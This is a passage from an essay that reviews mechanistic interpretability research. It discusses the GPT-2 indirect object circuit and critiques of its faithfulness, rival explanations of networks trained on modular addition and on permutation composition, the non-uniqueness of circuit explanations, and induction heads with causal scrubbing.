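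Samuel Marks and colleagues chose a task better suited to sparse autoencoder features. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Because profession and gender always matched, the data had no examples that could be used to train an ordinary correction. The researchers instead read the labels of the features that the classifier relied on and switched off those that seemed to concern gender. The resulting classifier depended much more on profession, so the labels were accurate enough to be useful and were not just-so stories.

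Even here, the simple baseline of deleting words that reveal gender, such as "she" and "his", from the biographies also removed much of the problem. A dictionary would have a clearer advantage with an unwanted concept that no short list of words reveals, and its defenders most need a success on that kind of task.

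## The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2

A claim about a circuit is more ambitious than a label for a single neuron or feature, because it describes how several parts of a model work together to produce an output. The most studied circuit in a language model performs one narrow task, identifying the indirect object of a sentence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

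In this sentence John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something. On 100,000 such sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The researchers measured the gap between the names in logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. The logit difference, Mary's score minus John's, averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John.

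Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains.

### The heads and their jobs

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. A head attends to the earlier tokens it draws information from.

Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that matter using path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced what one head sent to a chosen destination. The replacement came from the same sentence with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. If Mary's lead over John shrank, that connection carried something needed for the task.

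They started at the output and worked backwards. Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, raise Mary's score directly. These Name Mover heads attend from the end of the sentence to Mary and copy the name. The researchers tested the copying by calculating what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. For the Name Mover heads, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

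They then patched the inputs that determine where the Name Movers attend, and found four S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. These heads attend to the second "John" and make the Name Movers attend less to that name. Their signal contains the name to avoid and the position of the first "John", and the position matters more.

The S-Inhibition heads depend on earlier heads. Duplicate Token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend to the token just after the first "John", which they can find because Previous Token heads have marked that token with the name before it.

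The other two classes were unexpected. One consists of two Negative Name Mover heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to. The researchers discovered the other when they ablated all three Name Movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. They classed the eight most influential of these heads as Backup Name Movers. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

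The evidence for what the heads do is uneven. Duplicate Token heads also attended to repeats in sequences of random tokens, which is a good test on new data. But the researchers skipped some checks of the weights for lack of time. They also did not explain the MLPs, the blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers, though the model cannot do the task if every MLP after the first is ablated.

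### Three criteria, and where the circuit fell short

Wang and colleagues judge a circuit by three criteria. F(C) is the average logit difference when the heads in circuit C work normally and every other head is fixed at its average activation on the three-name sentences. M is the whole model, and C \ K is the circuit with a set of heads K also ablated.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
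- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there should be some K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness matters because a model may contain redundant circuits. Suppose it has two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can do the task alone. A researcher who reports only one will get a perfect faithfulness score. But ablating that circuit removes every component the researcher reported, while the model still does the task with the other circuit, so the completeness gap is large.

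There are too many sets K to try them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But a greedy search, which picked heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. The circuit therefore failed its hardest test, as Wang and colleagues themselves reported. The sets with large gaps mixed heads from several classes, and nobody had an explanation for them.

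The minimality test allows other heads to be ablated first, because ablating a backup head has no effect until the heads it replaces have been ablated too. Ablating each head in the circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low threshold.

The researchers also tried a smaller circuit without the Negative and Backup Name Movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. It did worse than the full circuit when they ablated random sets of heads or whole classes of them, though both circuits did about equally badly on the sets found by greedy search. Someone looking only for the best faithfulness score would have stopped before finding the backup heads.

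### What the 87% depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test with small changes. The original paper describes the circuit as connections between heads at particular tokens, but its test ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score rose to well over 100%. A score above 100% is also a mismatch, because it means the circuit's output favors Mary more strongly than the model's does.

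Replacing activations with those from a single other sentence, instead of an average, lowered the score, and so did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit made John the more likely answer.

The order of the arithmetic also affects the score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Averaging the differences first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which hides how badly the circuit can match the model on single prompts. Miller and colleagues found a wide spread between prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

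Scores were also higher when the sentence began "John and Mary" than when it began "Mary and John", with John as the giver in both. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for four circuits that an automatic method found in GPT-2, each on a different set of prompts. Even the circuit found only on the "Mary and John" order scored higher on the "John and Mary" order.

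Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing a head's activation with its average keeps information that is the same in every sentence, such as the fact that a name comes next. Setting the activation to zero removes that information too, so a circuit that passes this test must also include the parts that make the model output a name rather than another kind of word.

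Miller and colleagues showed that a circuit can depend on the ablation method, using a tiny network that researchers had written by hand. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Swapping in activations from another input leaves that information intact, but zeroing the connection destroys it, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Three automatic discovery methods had seemed to make mistakes on networks of this kind, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues compared their results with a reference circuit based on the same ablation.

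This argument justifies some of the variation, because different questions should have different answers, but it doesn't defend the 87% figure. A claim about connections at particular tokens should be tested on those connections, and the circuit overshot in that test.

### Six circuits put through formal tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with statistical tests. They applied three strict ones to six published circuits:

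- Equivalence compares the circuit with the model prompt by prompt. Each should score higher than the other about half the time, within ten percentage points.
- Independence ablates the circuit and checks whether the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Minimality checks whether removing any connection matters less than removing a connection that the researchers had added at random.

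| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two circuits written by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming a variable in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The hand-written circuits show that a circuit can pass the equivalence test, but the test counts wins and ignores their size. A circuit that reached 95% of the model's logit difference on every prompt would lose every comparison and fail. The indirect object circuit's failure is therefore weak evidence about how good it is.

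The other two failures are more informative. The independence result means that heads outside the circuit carry information about the task, which fits the large gaps the greedy search found. Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness. This doesn't quite contradict the original minimality result, which concerned whole heads and allowed other heads to be ablated first. Connections to the backup heads, for example, could seem to have no effect until the Name Movers are ablated.

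The circuit did much better in comparisons with random circuits. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and ablating it did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size. Whatever its flaws, it isn't a chance pattern of the kind a patient researcher could find anywhere in a large network.

### Prompts that repeat both names

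If the model discards repeated names, repeating Mary should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary before the final clause. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect, so the longer prompt did not cause the errors. This was a successful held-out prediction, though the researchers admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

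In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on similar prompts. The three-step procedure gives no answer if each name appears twice, and it should favour John if Mary appears three times and John twice.

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
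| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit outperformed the full model on prompts where, according to the explanation of how it works, it should have failed. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. The original prompts repeat only John, so the circuit includes a path from the second "John" to the Duplicate Token heads but none from a second "Mary". Researchers run the circuit by ablating every path outside it, so those heads receive no information about the second "Mary". They can then detect only that John is repeated, and the Name Movers select Mary every time. In the full model, S-Inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

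Nainani and colleagues then looked for new circuits on the altered prompts. The circuits they found reused all the original heads and shared 92% and 85% of their connections with the original circuit, adding only connections from the extra names. The heads therefore generalised well, but the three-step summary did not, because it doesn't explain how the full model still ranked Mary above the other name about 89% of the time when both names appeared twice.

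### Patching a pathway the model does not use

The S-Inhibition heads send the Name Movers information about which position to avoid, and a single direction in the activations might carry it. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) searched for such a direction by adjusting a candidate until patching along it changed the output as desired. Patching along a direction they found in the MLP of layer 8 removed 46.7% of the logit difference. But patching the whole MLP slightly increased the logit difference in favor of the right name.

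A network with three hidden units shows how this can happen. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x, and

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

so the output equals x. The signal travels through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose we now run the network on 1 and patch in the value from a run on 5, along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so the patch adds 2 to each. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has the same effect on the output as patching h₃, but it works through a pathway that is dormant on every real input.

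Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2. When they removed the part of the MLP direction that cannot reach the output, the direction's effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The search even found a stronger direction after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

They found a much better direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every head adds its output. Patching along it reversed the model's answer on 74.8% of prompts, and removing the part that the Name Movers cannot read made little difference. The S-Inhibition heads write to this direction, as expected from the circuit.

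Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend the search method, which some of them developed. They object that the test for an illusion also rejects good directions. It would reject h₃ itself in the three-unit network, because removing the part of that direction that cannot affect the output leaves only 20% of the patch's effect. They also point out that the MLP direction reversed the answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they regard as the search finding nothing.

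They are right that the test is unreliable on its own. The random weights and the patch of the whole MLP are better evidence that the direction was misleading. Their other objection is weaker. Cutting a typical logit difference of 3.5 by 46.7% reduces the odds in favor of Mary from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is a large effect even if Mary is still the more likely name. Both sides agree that this MLP carries little of the position signal.

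The original circuit is less vulnerable to this problem because Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of whole heads and did not search for directions. However, Lin and Liu (2026) complain in *Position* that Wang and colleagues never stated the assumptions behind their causal claim.

### Roles that last and a boundary that moves

The search by Wu and colleagues also gives independent evidence that the circuit includes the right heads, though a good deal of the information is spread among neighbouring heads. They left out one head at a time and measured how much worse their method became at changing the answer. In layer 8 it got worst without 8.6 or 8.10, both S-Inhibition heads, and in layer 9 without 9.9, a Name Mover. But when they applied the method to head 8.6 alone, it never changed the answer, and when they applied it to 8.6 and 8.10 together, it did so less than 20% of the time.

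That makes it hard to say where a circuit ends. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied circuits that automatic methods find by scoring every connection and keeping the highest scorers. Even exact scores in GPT-2 small varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. They then redrew the dataset at random 100 times, repeated the search, and measured overlap as the number of shared connections divided by the number in either circuit. The average overlap over three models and three tasks was 0.561, about the same as for two circuits of 18 connections that share 13 (13/23, or 0.57). With paraphrased prompts, the average was about 0.80.

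Changing the method's settings could alter the circuit even more. On the indirect object task in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one choice of settings gave a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.071. But the circuits in that comparison had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they were poor explanations anyway. Méloux and colleagues also note that counting all connections equally might hide a stable core. Their figures don't apply directly to the hand-made circuit, although its makers also had to choose prompts and cut-offs.

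A different definition of a circuit gives a far smaller one. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads whose activations, when copied from another prompt, usually make the model give that prompt's answer. The set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of five models that shared its architecture and differed from one another only in their random initialization. At a stricter threshold, some of the five needed three. These results are compatible with the larger circuit, because three heads can be enough to transfer an answer even if 26 take part in computing it.

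*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes small sets of directions, or cores, that control the answer in six models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The directions also worked on new sentences and names, which suggests that something about the mechanism is general. But their importance did not drop sharply at the edge of the core, so the researchers had to choose a cut-off.

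The roles assigned to the main heads have held up much better than the circuit's boundary. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of how models compensate for damage, treats the published roles as settled and builds its own test on them, with one revision to the role of the Negative Name Mover 10.7. Wang and colleagues had guessed that such heads help the model hedge its predictions, but later research identified 10.7 as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of a word that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. Their observation that the head lowers the score of the copied name still holds.

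## Rival explanations of networks trained on arithmetic

Nobody knows for certain how GPT-2 picks out an indirect object, so a critic can always suspect that the published circuit is a just-so story. Explanations of networks trained on a single arithmetic task are much easier to check, because the networks are tiny, researchers can run them on every possible input, and mathematicians understand the task completely. Even so, careful researchers have reached conflicting explanations of the same networks, so these networks are a good place to test how reliable the usual evidence is.

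### Addition with waves

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 5 = 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind chatbots, to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it rather suddenly began to get the rest right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

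From the weights, Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns each number into waves. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), which together give a point on a circle, and does the same for b. It then combines the two using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo 113.

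Take 3 + 6 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. The scores for the first two frequencies are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One wave already gives the right answer the highest score, but only by 0.38. Adding the second wave increases the lead to 1.60, because both waves peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. Modulo 113, a single wave would give the runner-up a score of 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, so the network needs several. It used five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

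The evidence is fuller than in most case studies. A formula with five adjustable coefficients, one for each wave, accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's roughly 1.4 million output numbers. Substituting the formula for the real outputs reduced the network's loss, a measure of its error, by about 80%. Removing any one of the five waves seriously harmed the network's performance, whereas removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The account also revealed that the waves began to form during training long before the network suddenly improved on unseen pairs, so the sudden improvement had a gradual cause. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of algorithm in a recurrent network, a different design that reads its inputs one at a time.

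### Averaging the points

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza, in networks that added modulo 59. They found it by fixing the attention so that the network gave every input equal weight. On their account, this network averages the points for a and b, which gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum land on one line through the centre, and each possible answer has its own pair of slices around such a line. The average lies further from the centre when a and b are close together on the circle, so the score becomes

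|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The two algorithms should therefore have difficulty with different sums. On a 12-hour clock, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs average to the centre, so a Pizza network with one circle can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, but a Clock network can. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the averaging network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza account predicts. The full network avoids these failures by using several circles that fail at different values of a − b.

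The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the outputs of the cut-down network. The Clock formula describes the wrong algorithm but still accounted for 75%, so a formula can fit the outputs fairly well without describing the algorithm the network uses.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of the attention and found that the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as it increased. However, only about a third of their successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean enough circles for either account to apply. Their cut-off for a clean circle was strict, but they also saw lines and three-dimensional curves that they did not explain.

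Two later papers, largely by the same researchers, argue that the known algorithms have more in common than this suggests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares them all to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 23 is the only number below 35 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5 and remainder 2 when divided by 7. Each remainder narrows the answer to an evenly spaced set, and the two sets share one member. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows the answer to a set of roughly equivalent numbers, and several frequencies together leave one. The theory implies that a network needs only about as many frequencies as the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in trained networks fitted this over a wide range of moduli. This was a proper test of the theory, but an account loose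 enough to cover both Clock and Pizza tells us less about any particular network.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenged the distinction in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to its neurons. The inputs formed the same disc of averaged points as in the Pizza network, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variance. Hundreds of newly trained networks, with either kind of attention, showed nearly the same pattern. The researchers concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

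This is good evidence about the first layer, but the two networks still differ. Zhong and colleagues had scored networks from 0 to 1 on how little their confidence in the right answer depends on a − b, and the example networks got 0.17 and 0.85. Most of the 2023 account also still holds, including the waves, the handful of frequencies and the final formula. The middle step, where the network was supposed to multiply waves together, is doubtful. The neurons seem to receive sums of waves, and setting negative values to zero then produces the products that Nanda and colleagues observed.

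### Two explanations of shuffling

The disagreement was sharper over networks that combine permutations. A permutation is a reordering, and five objects have 120 of them. The network receives two permutations and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both in turn.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained this with matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. Chughtai and colleagues argued that the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. To score a candidate answer c, it multiplies the result by the matrix that reverses c and adds up the diagonal, a sum that mathematicians call the trace. In the simplest matrices of this kind, the trace counts the objects that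 end up where they started. Reversing the right answer puts all five back, so the trace is 5. For a wrong answer it is at most 3, because four objects can't all be back in place while the fifth is not. (The network mostly uses a more compact version, with traces one lower.)

Their evidence resembled that for modular addition. Traces from two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the outputs. They could recover the product matrices from the neurons' activations, and removing the main product from those activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than guessing.

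Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same set-up and reached a different explanation in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They found that neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as the 24 permutations that move object 1 to place 5. Suppose a neuron checks whether the combined permutation is in that coset, and gives places 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The first permutation contributes the value of the place it moves object 1 to. The second contributes minus the value of the place whose contents it moves to place 5. If the first moves object 1 to place 2 and the second moves the contents of place 2 to place 5, the total is 2 − 2 = 0, and object 1 ends up in place 5. If the second moves the contents of place 4 to place 5 instead, the total is 2 + 2 = 4. Any total other than 0 rules the coset out. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of object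 and place, are enough to identify the permutation.

The two explanations predict similar outputs, so comparing outputs could not distinguish them. The trace equals the number of objects that c and the right answer put in the same place, and a network that adds up the cosets shared by c and the right answer computes the same number.

Stander and colleagues therefore looked for evidence inside the network. Over 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, usually far less. Apart from the simple case of whether a permutation is odd or even, they found no sign that the network multiplied matrices. They also changed the neurons so that a negative total became positive instead of zero. On the coset account this should help, because a negative total rules a group out just as a positive one does. The loss fell sharply, which the matrix account had not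 predicted. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the paper they were criticising, told them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that each team had correctly described only part of the mechanism. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Wu who answered Makelov and colleagues.) Chughtai and colleagues were right that each neuron draws on one set of matrices, and Stander and colleagues were right about the cosets. But the matrix account didn't explain how the multiplication happens inside the neurons, and the coset account left many of the weights unspecified.

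The missing structure is a small set of vectors that the matrices shuffle among themselves, much as turning or reflecting a tetrahedron moves its corners onto one another. For five objects, the most common set has five vectors in four dimensions. The permutations that send a given vector to the same place form a coset, so the new account explains the earlier observation. It also explains why the networks Chughtai and colleagues trained learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another, a question they had left open. The first kind needs a set of only 5 vectors, and the second a set of 10. A circuit needs one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so the first takes 25 neurons and the second 100.

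A neater explanation could still be a just-so story, so Wu and colleagues used each explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the next highest. It then calculates the most that this lead could shrink in the real network. If the lead is 6 and could shrink by at most 4, the right answer must still lead by at least 2 in the real network. If the lead could shrink by 7, the program has proved nothing about that input. The share of inputs for which the program proves the network right is the guaranteed minimum accuracy.

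A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program checks it against the real weights. The proof also has to be quicker than running the network on all 14,400 pairs, since that would establish the accuracy without any explanation. The new account meets this requirement because the idealised network is so symmetrical that a single input shows its lead on all of them. Checking the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, and trying every pair took 2.20 seconds.

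Wu and colleagues ran the programs on 100 networks whose true accuracy averaged 100%. The coset explanation gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for every network, and the matrix account gave no useful guarantee either, because its central step was still a black box. The new account guaranteed 50.4% on average, with at least 95% for 45 of the networks and zero for roughly half. When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that many of those networks differed from the account in specific ways, such as leaving out some pairs of vectors. In the 55 networks without these differences, the guarantee averaged 91.7%.

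A guarantee of zero means that the coset explanation, as Wu and colleagues translated it into a program, was too incomplete to account for the network's success. It does not refute the explanation itself, since they had to translate it from words and admit that they may have made overly pessimistic assumptions about whatever it left open. The usual experiments had not exposed this incompleteness. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that they knew the coset explanation could not fit, the results still supported the explanation.

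The test also limited what Wu and colleagues could claim for their own explanation. They claim to understand about half of the 100 networks, although all 100 had the features that the two earlier teams had described. Researchers who checked only for those features could have claimed to explain every network.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data could in principle single out one value. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if the evidence and the agreed tests leave only one candidate. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether interpretability researchers' usual tests leave only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to list every possible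 circuit in it.

The researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations. There were 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found another 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another.

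Researchers can explain the same neuron in different ways that all fit every input. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. A researcher who counts anything above 0.5 as "on" will label it an OR gate, and one who sets the threshold at 1.5 will label it an AND gate.

The circuits in GPT-2 varied when researchers changed the prompts or the settings, but here the network, the task and the tests all stayed the same. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four gates brought little further reduction.

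These counts probably exaggerate the difficulty for real case studies. XOR has only four basic inputs, which provide little evidence for choosing between explanations, and the counts include the same algorithm in a slightly different set of neurons as a separate explanation. A completeness test like the one Wang and colleagues used would presumably reject many of the 85 circuits, because each omits parts of the network that can do the same job without that circuit. The result still undermines the common inference that a perfectly fitting explanation is the right one, because a circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour exactly, with labels that fit every activation, may be one of thousands that do.

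### Choosing an explanation or keeping several

One response is to judge explanations by more than fit. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on the philosophy of science to ask which of two competing explanations a researcher should prefer. They argue that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification, general laws and the ability to explain several observations together. The permutation dispute shows the value of unification, since the account that combined both earlier findings also explained which matrices the networks learned most often and was the only one to yield useful guarantees.

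Simplicity is a less reliable guide. Méloux and colleagues found that it could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. Networks also don't always learn what people find simple. Chughtai and colleagues expected their networks to learn the matrices with the fewest dimensions, but the networks often learned larger ones.

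Another response is to stop asking for a single explanation. On the pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues describe without fully endorsing, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network, and several explanations can meet that standard. Physicists already accept this in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions.

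I think the pragmatic view is reasonable as long as the rival explanations give the same answer to the question being asked. The Clock and the Pizza both describe how a network can add, and either would do for a lecture on grokking. But the choice matters to someone who needs to know which sums a cut-down network will get wrong, because only the Pizza predicts difficulty adding numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

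## Induction heads: from a case study to a theory

Defenders of case studies often say that careful description prepares the way for theory, as Darwin's collecting did. The best support for this in interpretability is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Researchers at Anthropic described it in a very small model in 2021. Since then, other researchers have tested it, proved theorems about how it forms, and designed new kinds of language model with it in mind.

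### How two heads continue a pattern

If token B followed token A earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again. Suppose a model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley" and has just read "Mr Dursley met Mrs Durs". In the first layer, a previous-token head adds to each token's activations a record of the token before it:

| Token | Mr | D | urs | ley | met | Mrs | D | urs |
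| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record of the token before | none | Mr | D | urs | ley | met | Mrs | D |

In the next layer, the induction head compares the final "urs" with these records. The only matching record is at "ley", so the head attends to "ley" and raises that token's score as the next token. The circuit needs two layers because an attention head compares only pairs of tokens. Without the first head's record, the activations for "ley" would not show that "urs" came before it.

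Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define induction heads exactly in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They repeat a random sequence of tokens and check whether the head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one, and whether it raises that token's score. The model can't have memorised random pairs during training, so the test distinguishes the general rule from memorisation. The definition also makes the claim that a head is an induction head much easier to refute than most of the labels that GPT-4 wrote for neurons.

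Induction heads are defined by their behaviour, which more than one mechanism can produce. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, where the earlier head attends to the first "urs" and copies its position. The induction head then attends to the next position, which holds "ley".

### Six arguments for a larger claim

Olsson and colleagues also suggested that induction heads might perform most of the in-context learning in large language models. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones, because it has more preceding text to use. They measured it by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. In most of their models, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training. A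 difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

Literal copying could hardly account for all of that. They therefore proposed that the same heads also match things that are merely similar, such as an English word and its French translation. They gave six arguments and, unusually, graded each one. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads do *most* in-context learning:

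| Argument | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The heads form just as in-context learning jumps | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the design so that the heads can form sooner also moves the jump | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Ablating the heads greatly reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | Not tested |
| Some of the heads also do more abstract matching | | | Plausibility |
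| The known mechanism should help, and could extend to abstract matching | Weak | | |
| Large models resemble small ones on the same measurements | | | Analogy |

The second argument rests on a good experiment. Models with one layer can't form induction heads, and they never showed the jump. Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that each head could mix information about the preceding token into its comparisons. This made the first of the two heads unnecessary. One-layer models then showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier. The hypothesis had predicted this, and the experiment could have contradicted it.

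There is much less evidence for large models. The researchers analysed 34 models and ran more than 50,000 ablations, but they ran none on their full-scale models because the computation needed rises steeply with size. For abstract matching, they showed a few heads from a model with 13 billion parameters. They tested one of these on made-up lines that followed simple templates, and from "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird". On a range of similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention in the right places. The researchers call these examples anecdotal.

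They also named the rival explanation that worried them most. Other heads that work in combination might form during the same jump, and in large models those heads might contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. This is a fair way to present a case study, since a reader can see which claims are still hypotheses.

### How much the simple story leaves out

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts from 2022, introduced a demanding test for explanations of this kind. Any explanation implies that some activations don't matter to the behaviour it explains. The researcher replaces those activations with ones from an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the model should predict just as well as before.

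In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the Redwood researchers tried this on a two-layer model without MLPs, using tokens after which copying tends to help. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received a different text. The difference of 0.053 is the heads' contribution. An explanation's score is the share of this difference that the model recovers when everything unimportant under the explanation is computed from other texts.

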